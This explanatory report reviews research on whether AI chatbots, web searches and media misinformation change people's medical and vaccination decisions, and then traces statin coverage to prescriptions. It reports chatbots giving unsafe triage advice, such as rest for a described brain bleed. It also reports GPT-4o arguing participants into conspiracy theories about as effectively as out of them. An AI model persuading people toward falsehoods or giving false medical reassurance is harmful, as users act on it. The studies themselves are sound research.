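Surveys can't show whether people decide better or worse with AI than without it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache while at the cinema with friends. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, listed the conditions that could plausibly explain each one.

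Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each talked to a different AI model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) for as long as they liked. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a web search or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Most participants did this for two scenarios, giving 600 responses in each group.

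The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for the conditions that the models had mentioned.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

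The participants' own final answers were much worse. Those using any of the three models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of roughly 45%. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

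On average, the AI models could identify a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but they mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations. In at least half of the conversations where a relevant condition came up, the participant left it out of the final answer.

The first loss was partly due to what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the opening message left out important information. The participant added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16, whereas a doctor would have asked for the missing information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues more broadly that most tests give a model a problem already put into clinical terms, whereas patients describe their problems vaguely, play them down or misunderstand what kind of problem they have.

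The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and recommended calling Australia's emergency line, neither of which is useful in Britain.

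The second loss happened because participants couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage by patient-facing chatbots, describes a similar difficulty with advice about what to do. A single reply may combine self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, leaving a layperson unsure which applies now.

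These results mean that many unsafe answers will have no effect, because people don't simply do what a chatbot tells them. But the same people also ignore correct warnings, which then can't prevent injuries. In their trial, Wu and colleagues found something similar in doctors, who left out many of GPT-5.4's sound recommendations.

### Would current models do better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now several generations old. Newer models know more medicine, but the models' medical knowledge did not limit the participants. Without a participant, Llama 3 named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

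A newer model could still reduce the first loss by asking better questions and the second by giving one clear recommendation. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would lead real users to better decisions. Their experiment also shows that simulations are a poor way to find out. When AI models played the patients in place of the human participants, they chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than people did. The scenarios they did poorly on were also mostly different from those that people found hard.

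Some newer trials involve real patients, but they address other decisions. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) evaluates a chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment and gives them a summary with questions to ask. Its participants already planned to see a doctor, so it does not test whether AI advice keeps people from seeing one.

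Evidence on patients who are still deciding whether to seek care is scarce, even for older technology. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes only four studies, published between 2018 and 2024, and all four tools used fixed rules rather than machine learning. A Dutch study of a smartphone app recruited 4,456 people, but the reviewers could assess the accuracy of its advice for only 126. Only one of the four studies, of an American tool for people worried about COVID-19, judged its tool against the care patients later received.

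### How often a search changes a decision

Bean and colleagues found no difference in the average quality of decisions about care between people using AI and people using other sources. That could mean AI changed hardly anyone's mind, or that it improved some decisions and worsened as many others. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking each person for a decision before using AI and again afterward, but not by comparing group averages.

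*Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) compared people's answers to medical cases before and after they searched the web. In April 2019, 5,000 American adults were each given one of 48 short cases and asked to imagine it happening to a close relative. They named up to three possible diagnoses and chose how urgently the relative needed care. They then searched the internet for the answer, for 12 minutes on average, and answered again.

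The share of participants with a correct diagnosis rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. The share who correctly judged whether the case needed care within a day hardly changed, at 74.5% before and 74.1% after. Only 12.8% of the 5,000 participants changed that judgement, 311 from wrong to right and 329 from right to wrong.

| First judgement of urgency | Participants | Changed after searching |
|---|---|---|
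| Right | about 3,725 | 329 became wrong (9%) |
| Wrong | about 1,275 | 311 became right (24%) |

People who were initially wrong were more likely to change their minds, but there were fewer of them, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Searching led 1 in 15 participants to change a correct decision to an incorrect one, but an estimate based on the average alone would show no effect.

Even 12.8% may overstate how much a search changes behaviour. Levine and Mehrotra had no group that answered twice without searching, and some people would have changed their answers anyway. They also told everyone to look for the correct answer, which encourages people to reconsider. But a chatbot may well be more persuasive than a search, because it gives a direct recommendation about the person's own case rather than pages of general information.

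The two experiments suggest that neither tool has much effect on the average decision about care. People judged urgency no better after searching the web than before, and people who used AI did no better than those who mostly used web searches or their own knowledge. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different cases, countries and scales. Choosing correctly between two options is much easier than choosing between five, which accounts for at least some of the gap between 74% and 43%.

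### Voice assistants in 2018

The Hospitalist's *Can the Use of Siri, Alexa, and Google Assistant for Medical Information* summarises a 2018 study in which 54 people put medical problems to three voice assistants. For each assistant, each person received two questions about medicines and one emergency scenario, asked about them in their own words, and said what they would do next. An internist and a pharmacist rated how much harm each planned action could cause.

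Participants reported a planned action in 168 tasks. In 49 of them (29.2%) the action could have caused some harm, and in 27 (16.1%) it could have caused death. The 29% excludes tasks that ended without a planned action, so it is not the overall risk of using a voice assistant, though people sometimes quote it that way. If each participant attempted all nine tasks, there were 486, and about 10% led to a potentially harmful plan. The researchers also wrote the tasks so that a wrong decision could be dangerous.

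Siri completed the most tasks and was the most likely to lead to harm. Alexa was the least likely to, because it failed at most tasks and so often gave people nothing to act on. A modern chatbot almost always has an answer, so it would avoid Alexa's failures but would also give people more answers that could lead to harm.

The researchers analysed 44 of the harmful plans and attributed 20 to the participant, 13 to the assistant and 11 to both. In the most common pattern, seen in 9 cases, the participant left out part of the problem, the assistant answered the incomplete question correctly, and the participant accepted the answer. Six years later, Bean and colleagues saw people leave out crucial details in much the same way when talking to far more capable systems.

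### What people with real symptoms intend to do

Symptom checkers, which ask about symptoms and recommend a level of care, provide some evidence on people who are actually worried about their health. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, analysed 116,890 sessions completed between January and August 2025 on Symptomate, a free public website. Users could fill in a traditional questionnaire or talk to a language-model chatbot, but the same conventional software worked out the advice in both versions.

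At the end, users could say what they planned to do. Among those who answered, 34.3% of chatbot users and 29.2% of questionnaire users meant to follow the recommendation. The overall rates hide a striking pattern. (The figures for seeing a doctor come from subtracting the other three groups from the totals.)

| Recommendation | Meant to follow it: chatbot | Meant to follow it: questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
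| Look after yourself at home | 85% | 62% |
| See a doctor, routinely or urgently | 29% | 33% |
| Go to an emergency room | 24% | 11% |
| Call an ambulance | 12% | 5% |

People were far more willing to follow advice to stay at home than advice to get help. If the same is true of general chatbots, reassuring someone who is seriously ill is especially dangerous, because people tend to accept reassurance. False alarms would do less damage than their frequency suggests, since most people wouldn't act on them.

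A less worrying explanation for part of the pattern is that people stay at home by default, so many of the 85% would probably have done so without any advice. Those people don't count towards uptake. Marecka and colleagues did not compare the plans with each person's earlier intentions. Some of those who rejected an ambulance may also have planned to go to hospital by car or see a doctor that day, which would be much safer than doing nothing.

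The chatbot's higher rates are weak evidence that conversation makes advice more persuasive. Users chose which version they wanted, and few answered the question about their plans. Of those who started with the chatbot, 54% finished, and 31% of those who finished answered the question. For the questionnaire, 73% finished, and 6% of those who finished answered. Marecka and colleagues also work for Infermedica, which runs the website.

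### Imagined and real illness

In experiments with invented cases, the researchers know the right answer, everyone faces the same problem, and random assignment makes the groups comparable. If participants using AI do no better than others, the reason can't be that sicker people chose to use it. Transcripts also show where communication broke down, which surveys can't do.

People deciding what to do in an invented medical case don't have to wake their partner, pay for an ambulance or leave work, and they aren't frightened or in pain. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out the urgency and stress of a life-threatening illness. Fear could make people seek help sooner or cling to a reassuring answer.

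In an emergency, people seem much readier to send an imaginary relative to hospital than to go themselves, although the evidence comes from different questions put to different people. Before searching, Levine and Mehrotra's participants recognised in 87% of the emergency cases that the person needed care within a day. Of the Symptomate chatbot users advised to call an ambulance, 12% planned to do so, but that advice may often have been too cautious.

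Invented cases also tell participants about symptoms that a real patient may not notice or think worth mentioning, such as a stiff neck. This should make people worse at using chatbots in real life than in studies. But real patients also have advantages, since they can answer follow-up questions about their own bodies, come back an hour later, and ask someone else in the house.

In all of these experiments, participants only said what they or an imaginary patient would do. Even Symptomate's users reported only their intentions, which can differ from their behaviour. Vaccine researchers have studied this difference much more closely. KFF and Gallup asked people what they had already done, and Gallup also asked whether they had skipped visits because of AI.

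### From people to answers

The harm formula needs the share of answers that change what someone does, but Gallup's 14% is the share of people who skipped at least one visit in a month. If someone asks ten questions and skips one visit, one answer in ten changed whether they saw a doctor.

KFF's figures from May 2026 suggest that people who use AI for health at least monthly ask about nine questions a month on average, assuming daily users ask one question a day, weekly users one a week and monthly users one a month. Dividing 14% by nine gives about 1.5%, so roughly 1 or 2 in every 100 answers would lead someone to skip a visit. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys with different definitions. Daily users may well ask more than one question at a time, which would lower the percentage.

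Most of those answers are not about whether to see a doctor. If a fifth of them are, about 7% or 8% of that fifth lead to a skipped visit. That is a little below the 12.8% of people who changed their judgement of urgency, in either direction, after a web search. It is well below the 34% of Symptomate's chatbot users who intended to follow its advice, many of whom would have done the same anyway. For advice about whether to seek care, 10% is a reasonable working figure for uptake, and anything from 3% to 30% is plausible.

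People could act on other kinds of advice at quite different rates. Changing the dose of a medicine they already have takes less effort than going to hospital. In the Gallup survey, 46% of recent users had asked AI about the side effects of medicines, but neither Gallup nor KFF reports how many users then stopped taking a drug or took more of it.

People may also follow unsafe answers at a different rate from other answers. Denecke and Gabarron's participants were less willing to follow inaccurate replies, which suggests a rate below 10%. But Symptomate's users readily accepted advice to stay at home, so the rate may be higher for false reassurance. Measuring this directly would require following people who had received unsafe answers, and researchers who spotted such an answer would be ethically obliged to warn the patient, which could change what the patient did.

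## Does seeing vaccine misinformation stop people getting vaccinated?

Following people who have received an unsafe answer from a chatbot is hard, but researchers have spent years studying a similar problem, vaccine misinformation. They can show people a false post and ask whether they plan to get vaccinated. Social media companies can count how many users saw a post, and health services record vaccinations. These sources rarely cover the same people, so researchers have to make assumptions to combine them and estimate how many vaccinations misinformation has prevented.

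In the best experiments, seeing one false post lowers people's stated intention to get vaccinated by one or two percentage points. The effect on actual vaccination is less certain and probably smaller. But a years-long British scare about the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine coincided with a fall of about 12 percentage points in the recorded vaccination rate.

### False posts and stated intent

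*Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomized trial with about 8,000 people in the UK and the US. It took place in September 2020, three months before the UK approved its first COVID-19 vaccine. Some participants saw false posts about COVID-19 vaccines that had recently circulated online, and the others saw factual ones. The false posts lowered definite intent to get vaccinated by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the US, compared with the factual posts. The true effect in either country could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 9 points. Misinformation that sounded scientific was associated with larger falls.

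*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes this decline as small and says that misinformation's average effect on intentions in general is also small. Six points is small for a psychological experiment, but if every adult in the UK had seen the posts and reacted the same way, more than 3 million people would have become less sure about getting vaccinated.

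Most adults did not see the false posts. The trial used forced exposure, meaning researchers chose what each participant saw. This makes the comparison fair, since otherwise people who already distrusted vaccines might have sought out the false posts. But the 6 points apply only to people who see such posts and pay attention to them. Participants saw five in a row and answered questions soon afterwards, whereas someone scrolling through a feed might see one, hardly read it and forget it by the evening.

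The result also depends on what the comparison group saw. Suppose that 50% of people would definitely accept a vaccine if they saw no posts about vaccines, that factual posts raise this to 52%, and that false posts lower it to 46%. The gap between the group shown false posts and the group shown factual ones is 6 points, but misinformation caused only 4 of them. The 6-point figure is still the right measure of harm when false posts replace accurate ones, but not when they replace unrelated posts, where the harm is 4 points. The harm from an unsafe chatbot answer likewise depends on what would have happened without it.

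The biggest limitation is that Loomba and colleagues measured whether people intended to get vaccinated, not whether they did. Someone who moves from "definitely" to a more hesitant answer may still get the vaccine. The study found that fewer people would definitely accept a vaccine than herd immunity was likely to require, yet by the end of 2021 about nine in ten people in the UK aged 12 and over had received a first dose. Many of those who hesitated in 2020 must have changed their minds once the vaccine existed, their friends had taken it and a clinic had offered them a date.

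### Persuasion multiplied by exposure

In a study published in *Science* in May 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tried to solve the problem of forced exposure by combining experiments with records of what people actually saw. As MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains, they reasoned that content can change behaviour on a large scale only if it is both persuasive and widely seen. They measured persuasiveness and exposure separately and multiplied them.

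VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two persuasion experiments. In the first, 8,603 Americans reported their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine before and after seeing either a neutral post or one of 40 pieces of vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. A single piece of misinformation lowered intentions to vaccinate by 1.5 percentage points on average, though some pieces lowered them much more than others. In the second, 10,122 Americans did the same with 90 vaccine articles that Facebook users had shared widely.

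A separate group rated how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted the headlines were, and whether each one suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. Once Allen and her co-authors took that into account, it no longer mattered whether the headline was false, and there was no significant difference between mainstream and disreputable outlets.

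This let them predict the effect of headlines they had not tested. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to estimate the persuasive effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links that were published in the first three months of 2021 and shared publicly more than 100 times. They then multiplied each link's predicted effect by the number of times American Facebook users had viewed it.

An invented example shows why the multiplication matters. A platform with 1,000 users carries two stories. One falsely claims that a vaccine contains microchips. The other truthfully reports that a healthy woman died a week after her injection and leaves readers to assume that the vaccine killed her.

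| | Microchip story | Story about the death |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in intention per view | 3 points | 1 point |
| Views | 10 | 500 |
| People who no longer intend to get vaccinated | 0.3 | 5 |

The true story causes almost 17 times as much loss as the false one, even though the false one is three times as persuasive. Deleting every copy of the false story would therefore prevent about 6% of the total loss.

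Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million views on Facebook, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine-related links. CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre, reported that flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The most-viewed story, a *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated, received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

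The smaller figure is easy to check. Facebook had about 233 million American users, so 8.7 million views come to 0.037 views per user. At 1.5 points per view, that would lower intentions by a little over 0.05 points. For the larger figure, CIDRAP reports only that there were hundreds of millions of views. If there were 500 million, each view would have to lower intentions by about 1 point, which is somewhat less than the effect of a debunked falsehood and seems reasonable.

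Facebook showed flagged links to fewer people, so their low number of views may partly reflect successful moderation. The factor of 46 therefore does not show that fact-checking was pointless. VaccineNation reports that Allen and her co-authors attribute the low number of views to some combination of this downranking and a lack of interest among users. Without the downranking, people might have viewed flagged links far more often, which would have made the ratio smaller.

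### The estimate of 3 million missed vaccinations

Allen and her co-authors estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. MIT Sloan calls this analysis exploratory. A drop of 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users means about 5.4 million fewer people intending to get vaccinated, so the estimate implies that a little over half of them went unvaccinated as a result. This allows for people who would not have followed through anyway, but the calculation also relies on other assumptions.

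It assumes that seeing a headline on Facebook has the same effect as seeing one in a survey. Survey participants were paid or asked to look at the post, but many Facebook users would have scrolled past it. Participants may also guess what a study is about and adjust their answers, although comparing the post with a neutral one should remove much of that effect.

The effect also has to last until the person decides whether to get vaccinated. In early 2021 most Americans of working age were not yet eligible for a vaccine, so someone who saw the *Tribune* headline in January might have had three months to forget it, or to hear from vaccinated relatives. Some people who did hold back may have only delayed vaccination until that summer, though even a delay could be dangerous during a pandemic.

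Adding up the effects of each exposure to misinformation assumes that the tenth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first, which seems unlikely. Another headline can't reduce the intention to vaccinate of someone who has already decided against the vaccine, and someone who has seen nine similar stories will learn little from a tenth.

The scenario used for comparison, in which Facebook users never saw these stories, is also artificial. Many of the same stories were on television and news sites, where some users would have seen them anyway. As with AI answers, the harm added by exposure on Facebook is therefore smaller than the total effect of the story.

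However, the data left out photos, videos and text posts that did not contain a link, so Allen and her co-authors regard their estimate of the effect on intentions as a lower bound. The table shows how the estimate changes under some invented adjustments, each added to the ones above it.

| Assumption | Missed vaccinations |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3 million |
| Half of the effect fades before people decide | 1.5 million |
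| A headline in a feed has half the effect of one in a survey | 750,000 |
| Photos, videos and text posts did as much harm as links | 1.5 million |

None of these adjustments is extreme, and further ones could raise or lower the total. The order of magnitude is plausible, but 3 million is not a count of people who went unvaccinated. The comparison between flagged and unflagged content is more reliable than the total, because most of the doubtful assumptions affect both kinds of content equally.

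### Recorded vaccinations during the MMR scare

Britain's MMR scare allows a better test, because its effect can be measured with vaccination records instead of stated intentions. In February 1998 *The Lancet* published a paper by the doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues about 12 children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The paper raised the possibility of a link with the MMR vaccine, and Wakefield told a press conference that parents should choose separate vaccines. Large studies later found no link between MMR and autism, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

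In England, about 92% of children had received MMR by their second birthday in 1995–96. By 2003–04 the figure had dropped to about 80%, and it did not return to 91% until 2011–12. These figures record actual vaccinations, so they avoid the problem that people's stated intentions can differ from their behaviour. They slightly overstate the loss of protection because some parents paid for separate vaccines privately.

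Media coverage is an obvious explanation, but the national figures don't isolate its effect from everything else that happened. Parents talked to one another and to doctors and nurses, some of whom had doubts themselves. Politicians argued about separate vaccines, and in 2001 the prime minister, Tony Blair, declined to say whether his baby son had received MMR. Uptake was also already falling slightly when the paper came out. The whole country followed the story, so there was no unexposed group for comparison.

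The *South Wales Evening Post*, a local newspaper covering the Swansea area, began campaigning over the safety of the MMR vaccine in 1997, before Wakefield's paper appeared. Mason and Donnelly (2000), in *Impact of a local newspaper campaign on the uptake of the measles mumps and rubella vaccine*, compared MMR uptake in the newspaper's distribution area with uptake in the rest of Wales. It fell by about 14% in the distribution area and by about 2% elsewhere. Both areas received the same national news, so that news can't easily explain the difference.

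This is fairly strong evidence that the newspaper put parents off vaccination, though it is not as strong as a randomized trial. If Swansea already had a group of anxious parents, their worries could have prompted the newspaper's campaign, and their conversations could have lowered uptake even without it. Nobody recorded which parents read the articles, a gap that also complicates research on whether news coverage of medicines leads to deaths.

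The fall in Swansea is much larger than the 1.5 points from a single false post, but the two results are compatible. The newspaper ran its campaign for months, and its readers probably trusted it. Doctors' letters, neighbours and national news could then have reinforced the message. The scare also resembles what Allen and her co-authors found on Facebook, because most parents heard about it from mainstream news organisations.

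### Rare exposure and heavy consumers

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues doubt that online misinformation has such large effects on most people. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), they review research on false and extremist content on social media and conclude that exposure is rare and concentrated in a small minority. In one American study they cite, fewer than 1% of people consumed 85% of the vaccine-sceptical content between 2016 and 2019.

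They also object to large view counts given without a total for comparison. The 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the US in early 2023 received 776 million views between them, but this was only 0.04% of all views there, so 17 million views of a false video may be a tiny share of what people see. Counts of likes and shares can mislead even more, because people share different things from what they read. A rise in social media use alongside a fall in vaccination also does not show that one caused the other, and anti-vaccine movements existed centuries before Facebook.

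Browsing data supports the claim about exposure. In *The sources and correlates of exposure to vaccine-related (mis)information online*, Guess, Nyhan and colleagues tracked the web visits of 7,320 Americans between 2016 and 2019, for about 27 days per survey. In that time, 1.5% of respondents visited a vaccine-sceptical page. A person at the 99th percentile visited one such page, and the heaviest user visited 72. Guess and colleagues calculate that 18.5% of Americans see at least one in a year.

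That calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to see a sceptical page in any given month. If the same people keep returning to such pages, the true annual share is lower. On the other hand, the data covered only desktop and laptop computers and did not include what people read within Facebook, so they missed many opportunities for exposure.

Multiplying the number of views by the average effect of a view can considerably overestimate the vaccinations lost if a few people account for most of the views. Suppose 1,000 people see sceptical posts a total of 1,000 times, and each view lowers a person's chance of vaccination by 1.5 percentage points. If everyone sees one post, the group loses 15 vaccinations. If instead ten people account for 850 of the views, the other 990 people share 150 views and lose about two vaccinations. The ten heavy viewers can lose at most ten, however many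 posts they see, and probably lose fewer because most had already decided against the vaccine. The total is then between 2 and 12.

The apparent conflict between Budak and colleagues' conclusion and the estimate of 3 million missed vaccinations comes mostly from different definitions of misinformation. Watts is an author of both papers, and they agree that few people see outright falsehoods. More than a fifth of Facebook's American users saw the *Tribune* story, but a count of false posts or untrustworthy websites would have left it out. Budak and colleagues also identify mainstream media as an important way for false claims to reach a wide audience.

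Low average exposure to misinformation can hide serious harm to the people who see the most of it. Budak and colleagues accept this objection to their argument, and want platforms to measure exposure among heavy consumers as well as typical users. For infectious diseases, it also matters whether heavy consumers live near each other, because ten unvaccinated children in one school are much more likely to start a measles outbreak than ten scattered across a city.

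Misinformation may also work slowly, and an experiment that measures intentions within minutes can't detect doubts that build up over several years. Budak and colleagues answer that the effects of a single message tend to fade quickly, so they should accumulate mainly in people who see such messages often. This is reasonable for a typical social media user, but during the MMR scare ordinary newspaper readers saw the same claim repeatedly for years. Budak and colleagues also acknowledge possible indirect harms, such as lower public trust or pressure on news organisations to be more sensational, which a study of individual posts would miss.

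Evidence from whole communities suggests larger effects but is harder to interpret. The American Psychological Association's statement cites a study from early 2021 in which the amount of vaccine misinformation that Twitter users in a US county shared predicted changes in vaccine hesitancy there two to six days later. The misinformation may have caused the hesitancy, but a frightening news story could equally have increased both.

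Nearly all of this research comes from the US and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false content, because platforms spend less on moderation there and their software works less well in other languages. Countries without reliable news organisations may also have fewer sources to correct it.

### Conversations with AI about vaccines

Unlike a headline, a chatbot can respond to a person's own worry and keep talking for as long as they want. Researchers have tested whether this changes decisions about vaccines, mostly with chatbots that encourage vaccination. A study in which a chatbot tried to talk parents out of vaccinating their children would be hard to justify to an ethics committee.

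Two randomized trials concern the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited parents online if their children had not, or might not have, had the vaccine. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, worked with Chinese middle schools and randomly assigned parents to groups by their children's class.

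| | Sehgal and colleagues | Hou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,297 parents in the US, Canada and the UK | 2,671 parents of girls in China |
| Chatbot | GPT-4o, told to encourage vaccination | Purpose-built vaccine chatbot |
| Access | One conversation of at least three minutes | Two weeks, whenever parents wanted |
| Comparison | No message, or official leaflets | The usual local promotion |
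| Effect on intention | Rose at first, no difference after 45 days | No significant difference |
| Effect on vaccination | No increase after 45 days | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% |

The two trials seem to contradict each other. In the first, the chatbot changed parents' stated intentions but not their behavior, and in the second the reverse happened.

The parents' starting points probably explain some of this. Those in the first trial were reluctant, rating their likelihood of vaccinating the child at 27 out of 100 on average. A short chatbot conversation made them more willing for a while. An official leaflet did at least as well, and a small effect was still detectable after 45 days. More parents dropped out during the chatbot conversations than while reading the leaflets. If those who left were the ones the chatbot irritated, even its short-term effect may be overstated, although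 Sehgal and colleagues used statistical methods to allow for missing answers.

In China, by contrast, almost three-quarters of the parents were already willing to vaccinate their daughters, but most had not arranged it. They had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and many asked the chatbot about cost, availability and appointments as well as safety. Half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine within two weeks, compared with 18% of the other group. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents move towards getting their daughters vaccinated.

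Longer conversations do not explain the difference between the trials. Parents in the Chinese trial typically logged in once, and the median session lasted 2.9 minutes, almost exactly the minimum in the other trial. Part of the effect may have come from reminding parents about the vaccine, since the comparison group received nothing new. Most of the effect was also in bookings rather than vaccinations. Only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine by the end, against 1 in the comparison group, and some of the 75 families with appointments may not have kept them.

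Neither result can simply be reversed to predict what an anti-vaccine chatbot would do, because vaccinating a child takes effort and not vaccinating takes none. A parent has to find a clinic, make an appointment, sometimes pay, and turn up. A conversation could therefore make a parent slightly more willing without leading to a vaccination, while a slight drop in willingness could be enough for the parent to put off booking. The first trial found no effect on vaccination, but this is only weak reassurance that an anti-vaccine chatbot would have no effect either.

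Talking to an ordinary chatbot can also leave people better informed. *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues* reports that after students talked with ChatGPT about flu vaccination, their average misconception score fell from 2.93 to 2.43 and their attitudes became more positive. The study compared the same students before and after, so answering the questions twice may account for some of the change.

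The closest evidence on harmful persuasion concerns conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI model argue for or against it. They ran four experiments with 3,996 participants in total and measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

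| Model | Change after arguing for the theory | Change after arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

GPT-4o was about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them, unless its instructions required it to be truthful. Removing its safeguards made little difference because the standard version already argued for the theories. This is relevant to estimating the harm from jailbroken answers. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to argue for the theories. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, participants ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start.

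These changes are much larger than the effect of a headline, perhaps partly because a conversation contained about 35 factual claims on average. But the numbers are not directly comparable, because the scale measures belief and the headline experiments measured intention to get vaccinated. Costello and colleagues also chose undecided people, who should be the easiest to persuade. Even within the study, changes in belief did not fully carry over into behaviour. Participants whom the AI had argued out of a theory wrote noticeably more accurate mock social media posts, while those it had argued into one wrote much the same posts as before.

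The vaccine evidence gives a low figure for uptake in the harm formula. If a false post lowers intentions by 1.5 points and a little over half of that carries through to behaviour, fewer than 1 in 100 viewers go without a vaccine because of it. The working figure for a chatbot's advice about whether to seek care was higher, at 10%. That is reasonable because the person has asked for the advice, it concerns their own symptoms, and they may act on it within minutes. Someone who sees a misleading vaccine headline usually has weeks to forget it or hear better information.

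## When has misleading health information been traced to injury or death?

The vaccine studies measure missed vaccinations but not the illnesses that followed. Other researchers have tried to trace misleading information to heart attacks, COVID-19 deaths and poisonings, but none observed every step in the same people. Some counted what people did and used clinical trial results to calculate the injuries, while others counted the injuries and inferred what people had heard.

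### Statins on Australian television

Statins lower cholesterol, which reduces the risk of heart attacks and strokes. On 24 and 31 October 2013, *Catalyst*, a science series on Australia's national broadcaster, the ABC, questioned the link between cholesterol and heart disease and suggested that the benefits of statins were exaggerated. Nearly 1.5 million people watched each episode. The ABC later removed both episodes from the programme's website because they breached its impartiality standards, as The Conversation reported.

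Researchers at the University of Sydney and the Australian National University examined five years of prescription records for 191,833 statin users, who were mostly old, ill or on low incomes. After the broadcast, pharmacies dispensed 2.6% fewer statins each week than a model of the usual trend and seasonal swings predicted, and the numbers had not recovered eight months later. Sales of stomach-acid drugs, which similar people take, did not change.

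The best-known figure from this research, 60,897 people, is extrapolated from prescription counts. Australian pharmacies dispensed about 538,640 statin prescriptions a week, so a 2.6% fall means about 14,000 fewer a week, or 60,897 fewer a month. Most patients collect a statin once a month, so the researchers counted each missing monthly prescription as one person. They estimated that fewer than half of these people (28,784) had stopped taking the drug altogether. The rest of the fall came from patients who never started or who took their pills irregularly.

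The researchers also projected 1,522 to 2,900 heart attacks, strokes and similar events, but they did not count actual cases. In clinical trials, treating 40 people without heart disease with statins for five years prevented one such event, as did treating 21 people with heart disease. Dividing 60,897 by 40 and by 21 gives the two ends of the range. The projection therefore assumes that everyone affected stayed off statins for five years.

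The same records cast doubt on that assumption. After a newspaper story linked statins to diabetes and dementia in March 2012, dispensing fell by about 2%, then returned to normal within about a year. If the *Catalyst* effect also lasted a year, and the benefit of statins builds up evenly, the projection falls to between 300 and 580 events. The people who gave up statins may also have needed them less than average. Dispensing fell by 6.0% among people who took no other medicines for heart disease or diabetes, but by only 1.9% among those who took diabetes medicines.

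Prescription records don't show who watched the programme, but a National Heart Foundation survey asked 1,094 patients on cholesterol medicines whether they had. Of those who had watched, 11% said they had stopped their medicine, and another 12% said they had stopped and restarted. If a quarter of the 1.5 million viewers took a statin and 11% of that group stopped, that would be about 41,000 people, which fits the prescription records reasonably well. But some of those patients would have stopped anyway, and people who already disliked their pills may have been more likely to watch.

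### Statins in the British press

In October 2013 the *BMJ* published two articles critical of statins, one of which suggested that side effects might outweigh the benefits for people at low or intermediate risk. National news coverage of the debate peaked in March 2014. *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (Matthews, Herrett and colleagues, 2016) examined GP records covering about 7% of the UK population. After the coverage, patients' odds of failing to renew a statin prescription were 11% higher than expected among those without cardiovascular disease and 12% higher among those with it. The odds were back to normal six months later.

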